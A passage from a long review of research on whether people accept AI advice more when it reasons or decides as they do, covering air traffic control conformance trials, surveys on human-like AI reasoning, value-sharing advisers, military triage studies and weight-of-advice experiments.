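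Traffic affected acceptance as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, the higher acceptance had nothing to do with trust. The gap between their agreement with their own solutions and with a colleague's was also smaller in busy scenarios (0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in quiet ones), but this difference was only borderline significant. The busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, so the cause is uncertain.

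Controllers took longer to reject a colleague's solution than their own, averaging 7.2 seconds against 6.0. The researchers had expected the reverse, since a solution far from what a controller has in mind should be easy to recognise and refuse. Westin's explanation is that some of the advisories meant to match a controller's own solutions were a poor match for her habits, so she could reject them quickly.

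The researchers also varied how much authority the system had. One version carried out an advisory only if the controller accepted it, and another carried it out after 15 seconds unless the controller refused. MUFASA found no difference in acceptance between the two, although the 2013 paper cites studies in other fields in which people accepted automation less as its authority grew. Controllers rarely let the 15 seconds run out, so the two versions worked much the same in practice.

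The simulation differed from real work in that traffic moved at four times normal speed and controllers could not change an aircraft's altitude, one of their usual ways of resolving a conflict. Controllers also worked without advice first in every case, so some may have learned better solutions before they saw their old ones again.

### Why would controllers reject their own solutions?

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested three possible reasons. Controllers might be inconsistent, and no longer choose the solution they had used before. They might be biased against machines, or against advice from anyone. Or they might have been unable to tell from the display what the advice was for. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, five experienced and nine still in training. The researchers again turned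 each person's past solutions into advice. This time they used a single conflict, between two aircraft crossing at a right angle, which each person solved four times.

Inconsistency looks like the best explanation, but how consistent a controller is depends on what counts as the same solution. Six of the fourteen controllers always moved the same aircraft, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Eleven were consistent in whether the aircraft they moved passed behind or in front of the other one, with seven always choosing behind and four always in front. The remaining three did each twice.

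Controllers' accounts of their habits can differ from what they do. Seven controllers consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, but when the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve this conflict, none described that solution and four described the opposite. A "personal" adviser based on interviews might therefore suggest solutions that match nobody's behaviour.

Westin later analysed the unaided solutions from MUFASA and the follow-up together. Controllers tended to repeat their broad strategy but not the direction or exact size of the turn, and they often disagreed with one another. A replay in MUFASA reproduced one particular turn, which may have been only one of several that the controller would have been happy with. If so, some advisories that the researchers counted as conformal did not seem conformal to her, and MUFASA's gap of 18 percentage points may understate how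 much a true match would help.

The test of bias against machines produced very little usable evidence. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled on screen as coming from "Automation" or from "Human", meaning another controller. A technical fault lost part of one person's data, so most measures cover four people, but the acceptance records cover all five. Together they accepted 19 of 20 advisories, which leaves too few rejections to show what controllers object to. The one rejected advisory was the controller's own solution, labelled "Automation".

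In questionnaires, the controllers rated the "human" advice as somewhat safer and more efficient, although the solutions were the same under both labels. The largest difference, 19% in favour of the human source, was on which adviser solved conflicts more like they would. The label may have affected how familiar the same solution seemed. But two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout, so this finding reflects the opinions of three people.

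For the display test, the nine trainees used two versions of the Solution Space Diagram. One showed dangerous headings at the aircraft's current speed, as in MUFASA. The other showed dangerous combinations of heading and speed as triangles, which made it easier to see which aircraft was causing the problem. The trainees much preferred the triangles and said they understood the advisories better with them, but they accepted 72.2% of advisories with both displays.

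Neither display showed why the system had chosen one safe solution over another, so this was a weak test of explanation. The test was also flawed because the researchers had built the personal advice from solutions trainees gave while using the simpler display. The triangles encouraged some trainees to change speed as well as heading, so advice that matched their habits on the simpler display may not have matched them on the other.

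### How weak was the conformance effect?

The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories (77.8%) based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 (66.7%) based on a colleague's. Westin and colleagues state in their 2016 paper on the same nine trainees that the effect was not significant. With a difference of only two advisories, that is a fairer description than the 2015 paper's claim to have replicated the MUFASA result.

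The difference almost disappears when the experienced controllers are included. Across both tests, controllers accepted 23 of 28 advisories based on their own solutions and 22 of 28 based on someone else's. The sample is too small to rule out an effect as large as MUFASA's, but the results do not support one. The follow-up also used an averaged version of each person's past solutions instead of exact replays, which may have weakened the contrast between the two kinds of advisory.

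The experienced controllers accepted almost everything, while the trainees were choosier. Experience might be expected to make the effect stronger, because experts have more settled habits. But the comparison is weak evidence, since one group had five people, the other had nine, and each did a different test.

### MAHALO's three advisers

MAHALO went further by including an adviser that found its own solutions. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers and analysed data from 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden) after finding errors in two people's data. Cocchioni and colleagues report 35 participants in one place and 36 in another, and Linköping University also reports 36. The figure of 36 may include people who took part only in the first stage, since the training data contain 36 solutions from each of 36 controllers. The participants were much more experienced than MUFASA's, averaging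 21 years of experience in Italy and 16 in Sweden.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice, facing each of six scenarios six times. Four to six weeks later they returned to supervise an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a heading change whenever it detected a conflict. The experiment compared three sources of advice and three levels of transparency, and each controller met all nine combinations in each of two scenarios. The paths of the two aircraft crossed at 68 degrees in Scenario A and at 134 degrees in Scenario B.

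The three sources of advice worked as follows:

- The personal model aimed to do what the individual controller would do. The researchers had intended to train a neural network for each person, but 36 solutions were too few. They looked for consistent patterns in each person's solutions instead and wrote the advice from those.
- The group model was a neural network trained on everyone's solutions, 720 of them for the Italian trial and 1,296 for the Swedish one. It took an image of the Solution Space Diagram and chose among labels such as "turn aircraft A right by 11 to 15 degrees".
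- The optimised model used no controller's solutions. Its core was a geometric algorithm that treats other aircraft as repelling the one under control and its destination as attracting it. A learning program adjusted how early this algorithm acted and how much separation it aimed for, with the goals of keeping aircraft apart and minimising the detour.

At the lowest level of transparency, the controller saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added the Solution Space Diagram. The highest level added a written explanation, including the separation the advice was meant to achieve.

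### Results that changed with the scenario

The results did not fit a simple preference among controllers for solutions like their own, which should have made the personal model do best everywhere and the optimised model do worst.

| Trial and scenario | Separation the optimised model aimed for | Controllers' agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 miles | Optimised higher than personal and group |
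| Italy, B | 7.7 miles | No overall difference; it varied with transparency |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised higher than group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group higher than optimised |

In Italy's Scenario A, controllers generally accepted the optimised advice unchanged and made small changes to the rest. The separation they chose differed from the one proposed by an average of 0.54 miles with the optimised advice and 1.62 miles with the personal advice. They also rated the optimised advice as more like what they would have done. The optimised model apparently captured their preferences better than the personal model, even though it used no past solutions and the personal model was built from their own.

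In Sweden's Scenario B, by contrast, controllers agreed less with the optimised advice than with either alternative, and they often changed its heading or even reversed the turn. The personal model also led to smaller changes in separation than the optimised one.

Part of the explanation is that the personal models captured little that was specific to each controller. Each model was based on six solutions to the same conflict. A few controllers had solved it in nearly the same way every time, but most had varied the aircraft, the direction or the separation, which left the researchers with no stable habit to copy. The follow-up to MUFASA had found the same inconsistency.

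The optimised models were also very different in the two countries, because the researchers had given the learning program different options. In Italy, the model gave advice 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of about 15 degrees with a fairly tight margin. In Sweden, it waited 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for a margin of more than 10 miles. The results could equally mean that controllers like early, small turns and dislike late advice with a wide margin, whoever proposes it, so they do not show that Italians like machines more than Swedes do.

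The Italian result is more relevant to unfamiliar solutions. The optimised advice there came earlier, turned the aircraft less and left less space than most of the personal models did. Although it was unusual by these measures, controllers preferred it in one scenario and did not clearly reject it in the other. Professionals can evidently prefer an unfamiliar solution when they can see that it is good, but one scenario with eighteen controllers cannot show how often that happens.

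### What transparency revealed

Transparency had no main effect on how controllers responded. Westin and colleagues had expected it to make controllers respond more favourably, but any trends in the results were towards less favourable responses.

To find out why, the researchers split the controllers in each trial into two halves, according to how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. When shown more of the reasoning, controllers in the closer half tended to respond as well or better, while those in the farther half tended to agree less with the advice and change it more. In Italy's Scenario B, at the highest level of transparency, the median controller in the closer half left the proposed separation unchanged, while the median controller in the farther half changed it by 2.57 miles.

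Transparency probably gave controllers a reason to change the advice. A sentence giving the target separation shows how far apart the aircraft will pass, which a line on the screen does not. A controller who prefers 6 miles can then see that the machine's target is 10 and change the advice, so from her point of view the transparency was useful.

The pattern is probably real, but its details may not be reliable. Each half contained only seven or nine people, and in Italy's Scenario B the halves were separated by about a tenth of a mile, so some "closer" and "farther" controllers had almost identical habits. The researchers also made 84 comparisons between the halves, covering seven measures in four scenarios at three levels of transparency. About four of these would look significant by chance. Eleven did, and one of those went against the pattern.

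### Guidelines firmer than the findings

Cocchioni and colleagues drew up twenty guidelines based on MAHALO's results, controllers' comments and workshops. They state that controllers are more likely to accept and agree with a system that adapts to individual preferences, and that such a system needs less transparency. They say the benefit is greatest when conformance is high and transparency is low, a combination the project's table labels "confusing".

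The experiment only partly supports this. Controllers agreed clearly more with the personal model than with the optimised one in one of the four scenarios, and clearly less in another. Another guideline is that advice based on a group's preferences brings no added acceptance or agreement, but in Sweden's Scenario B controllers preferred the group model to the optimised one. The claim that personalised systems need less transparency is plausible, but this trial is weak evidence for it because transparency had no main effect.

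Other guidelines are closer to the evidence. Cocchioni and colleagues single out separation distance as suitable for personalisation, and they warn that transparency can reduce acceptance. They also advise against building systems that only copy people. They think a system should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain any departures from them. This advice is sensible, but MAHALO did not test such a system.

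### Building acceptability into the algorithm

Two designs published in 2026 try to produce solutions that controllers will accept from the start, instead of finding an optimal answer and then persuading them to accept it. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe Agent Mallard, a program that works from a ranked list of strategies controllers already use. They argue that optimising programs often propose manoeuvres that are mathematically sound but look erratic to a controller and are awkward to give as spoken instructions.

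Mallard assumes that aircraft follow fixed routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to each side. It simulates the next hour of traffic, including changes in wind, slow responses from pilots and a loss of radio contact. If two aircraft would meet head-on, it first tries moving each into the lane on its own left, or each into the lane on its own right, which puts 7 miles between them. It then simulates the whole sector again. If the change creates a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to resolve that too. If it can't, it goes back and tries the next strategy, such as sending one aircraft lower. If nothing works within three layers of changes, it uses an emergency change of height and alerts a controller.

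Mallard stops at the first plan that is safe for everyone, even if a strategy further down the list would give a shorter route. It also cannot invent a new type of manoeuvre. Kent and colleagues accept both limits in exchange for plans that a controller can recognise. In preliminary walkthroughs, British controllers said that the program's logic broadly resembled their own. That is encouraging, but they did not have to act on its advice, and Mallard has yet to complete the kind of formal assessment that *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) addresses.

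*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes a program that searches for routes within the range of safe options and makes that range visible, rather than copying anyone's habits. For each aircraft, the program works out which points on a grid the aircraft can reach without a conflict, then looks for a route through those points with little delay and few turns. A controller can see the zones that rule out certain points, so she can check why the route avoids them. She could also change how much weight the program gives to separation and to delay, the kind of adjustment that MAHALO's findings on separation call for.

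Showing controllers their safe options already has some practical backing. In 2024 the control centre at Maastricht introduced a display called LORD, which uses the same concept as the Solution Space Diagram. It shows controllers their room for manoeuvre and leaves the solution to them, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar advice. Zou and colleagues' program does propose a solution, but they have not yet tested whether controllers understand it better or trust it more.

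### What conformity may cost

Making advice more familiar can make it worse. In the earlier example of two aircraft 40 miles from their crossing, suppose the aircraft that turns flies until it is level with the crossing, then returns to its route at the same angle. A 5-mile margin adds about 1.2 miles to its flight, and a 10-mile margin adds about 5 miles. A machine that copies a controller who prefers 10 miles will impose the longer detour every time. She may have good reasons for the wider margin, such as uncertain winds or a heavy workload, but the machine would copy the habit even when those reasons do not apply.

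Making a program easier to follow can also make it less likely to find a route. Zou and colleagues compared several ways for their program to detect conflicts. The method that produces visible conflict zones found a suitable route in 98.52% of cases, compared with 99.67% for a method that calculates the distance between each pair of aircraft, but the conflict-zone method was more than three times as fast. Restricting each route to a single turn, as some existing displays do for simplicity, had a larger effect, making the program fail much more often as traffic grew.

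Westin also points out that controllers usually work in pairs and hand aircraft over to one another. A controller who takes over a sector has to understand what her colleague was doing, which is harder if each of them gets advice in a different style. Training is normally meant to make working styles more alike. Cocchioni and colleagues acknowledge that personalised advice could make the whole system less efficient, and recommend measuring it against performance targets before anyone adopts it.

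Another risk is that conformance can raise acceptance without improving the advice. The 2015 paper proposes using this effect to introduce new systems. A machine would copy the controller at first, then move gradually towards better solutions as she came to trust it. Nobody in these projects tried this. While the machine copies her, its good results mainly show that her own solutions work, so they give her little reason to trust the different solutions it would propose later.

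## At equal accuracy, do people prefer a machine that reasons as they do?

In the air traffic trials, advisers that worked differently also gave different advice. The controllers in MAHALO may have preferred one adviser because it suggested earlier turns or left a more comfortable margin, whatever they thought of its method. A survey can avoid this problem by describing several systems as equally accurate and asking people which they would rather use.

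Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans this question as part of an argument that developers should build AI that reasons like its users. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly.

### Three imaginary systems

Everyone read descriptions of three kinds of AI:

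- Process-hidden AI cannot accurately tell you how it reached its answer.
- Machine-reasoning AI accurately explains its reasoning, but this can feel foreign and is very different from the way you usually make such decisions.
- Human-reasoning AI also explains itself accurately, and its designers meant its reasoning to mirror how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem.

Machine-reasoning AI has an unfamiliar method, while process-hidden AI has an opaque one, so comparing human-reasoning AI with machine-reasoning AI nearly isolates the effect of familiarity. But "thoughtful" and "informed" are more flattering than "foreign", so some people may have chosen human-reasoning AI because it sounded more sensible. A thoughtful, informed person may also reason quite differently from the respondent, so the comparison tests human-like reasoning in general more than strategic conformance.

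Keswani and colleagues asked people whether they could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer human-reasoning AI, and 86.6% said yes. This is a low bar, since one scenario is enough for a yes. The researchers did not ask the same question about machine-reasoning AI, and a large majority might have said yes to that too.

When people described these scenarios, they often mentioned medical decisions, relationships, money and moral questions, but many were asking for an explanation. Some wanted to learn how to solve a maths problem, find the step where the logic went wrong, or justify a decision to colleagues. Machine-reasoning AI also explains itself, so it could meet some of these needs if people could follow its explanations. One person wanted human-reasoning AI for help with feelings and machine-reasoning AI for finding new ways to solve problems.

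### Five domains out of sixteen

The researchers then asked which system people would rely on in each of 16 domains, again at equal accuracy. A significant majority chose human-reasoning AI in five of them. The paper lists these as moral dilemmas, medical allocations, bail and military targeting, which makes five if medical allocations count as two, since the questionnaire listed ventilators and kidneys separately.

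| Preference | Domains |
|---|---|
| Human-reasoning AI, by a significant majority | Advice on a moral dilemma; who gets a ventilator; who gets a kidney; parole or bail; whom a missile should target |
| Leaning towards machine-reasoning AI | Fixing a software error; comparing the risks of investments; flagging card fraud |
| Often no preference, with some leaning towards process-hidden AI | Forecasting the weather; scheduling a team's meetings |

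The five domains had to pass a strict test. With 142 people and a correction for testing 16 domains at once, roughly 62% had to choose human-reasoning AI for the majority to be significant, and people could also say they had no preference. Human-reasoning AI may therefore have been the most popular choice in other domains without reaching a majority.

In the five domains, people disagree about the right answer, and the decision may badly hurt someone. Where people leaned towards machine-reasoning AI, it usually becomes clear later whether the answer was right, for example when the software runs again or a cardholder confirms that she did not make a purchase. High stakes alone do not explain the difference, because the questionnaire also asked about steering a missile to a target already chosen, which does not seem to be among the five. Disagreement about values does not fully explain it either,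 because choosing which distress signals a rescue team should answer first also means deciding who gets help, and that task fell short of a significant majority on this count.

### How much likeness matters

Keswani and colleagues asked in more detail about two life-and-death cases, an autonomous car facing an unavoidable accident and a hospital system allocating kidneys. Most people rated accuracy as essential. Over a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter rated this very desirable. More than half also gave one of these two ratings to truthful explanations, easily understandable explanations, a way to adjust the AI's reasoning, and correction of errors or biases they would be prone to themselves.

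So people wanted a machine to decide as they would and to correct their mistakes. These wishes are compatible if people meant how they would decide when their judgment is good, but a machine that copied their past decisions would repeat those mistakes.

People also rated how much each quality would affect their trust when the stakes were low and when they were high, on a scale from 0 to 5. Every quality mattered more when the stakes were high, but the average rating for likeness rose the least, by 0.37 points, compared with 0.80 for a clear explanation, 0.76 for correcting errors and 0.65 for accuracy.

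Finally, people ranked six systems for the car and kidney cases. Human-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and adjustable came first, followed by the same system without the option to adjust it. Machine-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and adjustable came third, ahead of machine-reasoning AI without those advantages and of process-hidden AI. People therefore ranked a system lower when its reasoning was unfamiliar, even if they could follow and change it, but they did not rank it last.

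The descriptions exaggerate that drawback. In them, machine-reasoning AI used a process very different from the one "you would want to use", while human-reasoning AI closely mirrored what the person would want. Anyone who accepted these descriptions had little reason to rank machine-reasoning AI first. The options also included no human-reasoning AI that was hard to understand, so the ranking cannot show whether people would give up clarity for reasoning like their own.

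### What "equally accurate" leaves open

Accuracy is hard to define in the domains where likeness mattered most. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions that have no agreed right answer. Its manager pointed out that conventional tests of AI need people to agree on the right outcomes first. If doctors disagree about which patient should get a kidney, nobody can count a system's correct allocations, and telling respondents that two systems are equally accurate gives them little information.

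Keswani and colleagues dealt with this in the ranking task by defining accuracy as how well a system's decisions match those the respondent would make with enough time and information. The definition is reasonable, but it makes equal accuracy mean equal agreement with the respondent. People were therefore choosing between systems that would match their own decisions equally often, one of them for reasons they did not share.

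Even in domains with right answers, two systems with the same average accuracy can fail on different cases. A person may choose the more familiar one because they expect its failures to be easier to foresee. The X-ray and Go examples suggest that this is a sensible reason.

The survey also cannot measure how strongly people hold their preference. Someone who would give up ten percentage points of accuracy for familiar reasoning gives the same answer as someone who would not give up half a point. Real systems are seldom equally accurate, and people usually care a lot about accuracy. *The algorithm will see you now?*, a University of Michigan account of a survey on medical AI, reports that performance mattered more to participants than having a human in the loop. If people use similarity to their own reasoning only to break ties, it will rarely decide which system they use.

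### Sharing the reasons but not the decision

A system can share a person's reasons and still recommend something else. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement on reasons from agreement on recommendations by letting 121 people in the United States and Britain choose among advisers with different combinations of the two. The advisers' reasons were moral values, expressed in justifications that a language model wrote to order, so the results bear only indirectly on technical methods such as an optimiser's search for a flight path.

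Participants filled in a questionnaire about their personal values, then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set one value against another. In one, you can go to your friend Maya's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. If your answers placed caring for others above achievement, the researchers took the party to be the decision your values favoured. One adviser recommended the party because being there shows Maya that you care. Another recommended it because keeping commitments under pressure would show competence and help your reputation. A third recommended staying home because friendship lasts longer if you do not overextend yourself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

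| What the adviser shared | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | 31% |
| Decision only | 29% |
| Reasons only | 40% |

People preferred the adviser that shared only their reasons by 8 to 10 percentage points, and both differences were statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about, as they might value a friend who plays devil's advocate, but acknowledge that they did not measure whether anyone was looking for one.

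The result supports a preference for shared reasons less strongly than it seems to. The simplest test compares the two advisers that recommended the same decision and differed only in their reasons. Participants chose one 31% of the time and the other 29%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The numbers would look much the same if participants had ignored the advisers' reasons. Two advisers recommended the decision that a participant's values favoured, and one recommended the opposite. If participants wanted the favoured decision 60% of the time and picked at random between the two advisers who offered it, each of those advisers would get 30% of the choices and the third would get 40%. This is plausible because Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from a general questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do about Maya's party. A fourth adviser who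 shared neither the decision nor the reasons would have helped to show whether the reasons mattered. The researchers wrote such a reply for every dilemma but did not show it to participants.

### From asking to delegating

Participants then considered new tasks, such as answering an apology, screening job candidates or dividing a charity donation. They chose which adviser to consult, which to let draft a message for their review, or which to let act on their behalf, and this time they could refuse all three. They did not see what the advisers would do, so they had to judge from the earlier replies.

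When people handed over decisions, their preference for the adviser that shared only their reasons faded. Compared with the first part of the study, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from that adviser to the one that shared both their decision and their reasons, and no adviser was a clear favourite. People may care more about the decision when they delegate it, but the tasks had also changed and the advice was no longer in front of them, so the cause of the shift is unclear.

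Refusals changed more. People turned down every adviser, always including one that shared both their decisions and their reasons, in 12% of the choices about whom to consult, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. The rise from 12% to 38% is the most reliable comparison because consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, while drafting involved different ones. People who more strongly preferred one value over its rival also refused more often to consult an adviser or let it draft, although one might expect them to gain most from an adviser that shared their values.

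### Who gets treated first

Experts disagree about triage, the high-stakes task of deciding which casualties to treat first. In *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, Summerville, de Visser and colleagues (2025) studied it as a case with no single right answer. According to Keswani and colleagues' summary, both people recruited online and military triage experts were more likely to trust an AI, and to delegate to it, if they saw it as making medical decisions the way they would.

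McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, give the design and effect sizes for a trial with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The trial was part of DARPA's programme, and Summerville was among the researchers. They first measured four tendencies:

- how far a medic gives lower priority to patients who were to blame for the situation
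- how far she favours patients from her own unit
- how much weight she gives to her own safety
- whether she would rather search for more casualties or stay with the ones she has

The researchers then showed each medic decisions from several AI systems. One was set to priorities close to her own, another to priorities far from them, and a baseline system had no such setting. She rated her trust in each system and chose which one she would delegate to.

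Medics trusted a system more when its decisions more closely matched their own, but the link was modest. The correlation was 0.22 or 0.23, depending on whether the system matched one tendency or several, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The link with delegation looks much stronger. Medics chose the matched system over the baseline in 85% of forced choices, and each additional point on the researchers' alignment score multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75. Both findings can hold because a medic who trusts one system only slightly more can still choose it every time. Unlike Park's participants, however, the medics could not refuse both systems, so the 85% does not show that they were willing to delegate triage at all.

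*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for the same programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants judged an AI's triage decisions, which either matched or contradicted their own. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. For example, if half of people would give at least a middling rating to an AI that contradicted them, about 65% would do so for an AI that agreed with them.

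In both trials, the similarity between person and machine was in their decisions. McVay and colleagues' systems ran on language models such as Mistral and DeepSeek, which may work very differently from a medic's thinking. A medic could learn from the systems' decisions how they ranked patients, for example whether they favoured her own unit. In Lee and See's terms, this is information about purpose more than process. The trials give good evidence that people prefer to delegate to a machine that shares their priorities, but almost no evidence about whether they mind how it calculates.

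### The argument for machines that reason like their users

Keswani and colleagues do not claim that human-like reasoning is always best. They argue that it may be the only kind some people, organisations or governments will trust to act for them when the stakes are high, and they give several reasons:

- People tend to interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own, so they need more effort to follow unfamiliar reasoning.
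- A user who understands the reasons behind a decision can better predict where the system will fail.
- A machine that acts in someone's name on a moral matter should act for reasons that person accepts.

The claim about effort is plausible, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning makes a machine's explanations easier to understand. They also cite a study in which dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanation overlapped with their own, though this could reflect agreement as much as understanding. The claim about prediction holds only if the machine reasons as it says it does, and the language model that described carrying the 1 did not. Keswani and colleagues therefore require faithful explanations, but concede that many current methods cannot provide verifiable ones.

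The moral reason fits the data best. Most of the domains where people preferred AI that reasons as they do were moral, and medics preferred systems that shared their priorities. But the refusals in Park's study count against the broader claim that unfamiliar reasoning holds back adoption. Many people would not let an adviser act for them even when its values and decisions matched their own, so something other than unfamiliar reasoning was stopping them.

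Building such a machine also requires knowing how its user reasons. Several earlier projects modelled people's choices as sums of weighted factors, but many people interviewed about allocating kidneys described using thresholds instead. Someone might, for example, treat all patients who would gain at least ten years of life alike, then choose whoever has waited longest. A weighted sum could reproduce most of that person's choices and still select a patient who would gain 30 years but joined the list last month. People's choices can also conflict with how they describe their reasoning. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They think the machine should follow reasoning that she endorses, and suggest showing her the conflict and asking her to resolve it.

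People may not need a machine's reasoning to match their own exactly. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which medics would delegate to a colleague who takes more or fewer personal risks than they do, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in triage were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who put their own side first. People seem to tolerate some differences in reasoning and reject others, so a single similarity score could hide a difference that would make them unwilling to delegate.

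### The argument for machines that reason differently

The main argument against preferring a machine that reasons as people do is that a machine with a different method can catch errors that people miss. Suppose a doctor and a machine each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses wrong. If the machine reasons exactly as she does, it makes the same 20 errors, so its answers never alert her to a mistake. If their errors are unrelated, then on average they are both wrong in 4 cases and disagree in 32. In 16 of those 32, she is wrong and the machine is right.

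She benefits only if she can tell which of them is right. If she always keeps her own answer, she still makes 20 errors. If she tosses a coin in the 32 disputed cases, she gets 16 wrong on average, and the 4 shared errors bring the total back to 20. A different method gives her more chances to correct herself, but she can use them only with a second look, a further test or some knowledge of the machine's strengths. This may help explain why studies disagree, as Keswani and colleagues note, about whether a machine's different approach improves the performance of people working with it.

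A machine that reasons like its user can also make that user less careful. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people already tend to trust AI too much, even in serious decisions, and that systems meant to serve human goals will often have to detect and counter this. In the triage trials, matching people's decisions raised their trust in the system, but triage has no agreed answers, so nobody could say whether the system had improved. Where right answers do exist, a machine that makes the same mistakes as its user would be most persuasive when both are wrong.

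People in these studies seem to see some value in a machine that reasons differently from them. They leaned towards AI that reasons like a machine for detecting software faults and card fraud, where a different method could find something they had overlooked. More than half thought it essential or very desirable that a machine making decisions about cars or kidneys should correct their own errors and biases. The case for a different method is weaker where the disagreement is about values. A medic who refuses to favour her own unit would not think that a machine that favours it had corrected a mistake of hers.

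Many decisions involve both prediction and value judgement. To allocate a kidney, a hospital has to predict how many years each patient would gain, then decide how much those years should count against time on the waiting list. An unfamiliar method might make better predictions, which doctors could check against past patients' records, while staff set the priorities by rules they recognise. Keswani and colleagues described each of their systems as reasoning in one way throughout, so a person who chose AI that reasons like a human for kidney allocation may not have objected to an unfamiliar method of predicting survival.

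## Is it the method that costs trust, or disagreement, odd errors and the machine label?

A machine that solves problems in an unfamiliar way could lose a user's trust even if the user has no objection to the method. Its answers often differ from what the user expected, and its mistakes can look strange. The user also knows that the answers came from a machine, and may feel that they do not understand it. Researchers have studied all four possible causes, mostly with members of the public or students doing short tasks.

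### Disagreement

The weight of advice, the measure mentioned earlier of how far people move towards a machine's answer, has a simple formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a driver expects a delivery round to take 100 minutes, a program's estimate is 160, and she settles on 120. She has moved 20 of the 60 minutes between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the advice is one third. The weight ranges from 0, if she ignores the advice, to 1, if she adopts it.

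People discount advice even when no machine is involved. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then showed them another student's estimate. On average, they moved 27% of the way towards that estimate, although the advisers were at least as accurate as the people they advised. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets, found that people moved 37% of the way when they had no particular reason to think the advice good or bad. If people move a third of the way towards a machine's answer, the machine therefore has about as much influence as a stranger would.

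The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their first estimate. In a second experiment, Yaniv gave 48 students advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years away from their first estimates, and grouped the students by how accurate those estimates were.

| | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
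| Less knowledgeable students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The more knowledgeable students gave distant advice about half the weight of near advice, while the others showed no clear pattern. *Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is* shows that such discounting can follow from rational inference if people know more about their own competence than about the adviser's. Someone confident that she can date an event to within 20 years should doubt an adviser whose date is 90 years from hers.

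People also give little weight to advice that is very close to their own estimate, but for a different reason. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, asked 27 students to estimate the distances between European capitals, then gave them advice that was between 5% and 75% above or below each estimate. The weight was low for the nearest advice, rose steeply as the advice got further away, and then slowly declined. When the advice was nearest, students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. They had used the advice as confirmation, which the weight does not measure. A machine that reasons like its user would often give her roughly the answer she already had and make her more confident in it.

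The students also changed their estimates by more as the advice got further from their own, even though they gave it less weight. In the delivery example, if the program estimates 120 minutes and the driver moves from 100 to 110, the weight is one half. If it estimates 160 and she moves to 120, she has moved twice as far, but the weight is only one third. Someone comparing a familiar program with an unfamiliar one could therefore conclude that either had more influence, depending on the measure, even if the difference came only from how far each program's advice was from the person's first estimate.

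A machine can change people's minds even when it strongly disagrees with them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans estimated the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI assistant said whether the person was more likely to be over 21 or not. People who were nearly certain changed their estimates the most when the assistant contradicted them, and hardly at all when it agreed. They had more room to move when contradicted, since a person who starts at 5% can go up by 95 points but down by only 5, though they could also have ignored the assistant.

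When the answer is yes or no, people can't compromise between their own answer and the AI's, and they mostly keep their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. When the AI was right and a person had first answered differently, the person switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. Other people judged disputed cases without seeing any advice, and where the AI was right, 71% of their judgments agreed with it. People who had first answered differently therefore rejected about two-thirds of the correct answers, even though most people could reach those answers unaided. This suggests that rejection at this rate does not require an unfamiliar method, or even an unfamiliar answer.

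### Odd errors

Machines also tend to make different mistakes from people. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* found that even image classifiers that are more accurate than people overall differ consistently from human perception. If users dislike strange mistakes, an unfamiliar method could lose their trust because of its errors, whatever they think of the method itself.

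Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested this while holding accuracy equal. They used three tasks: judging whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to see the other person again. For each task, about 100 people first answered 50 questions without help. Their answers showed which questions people found hard.

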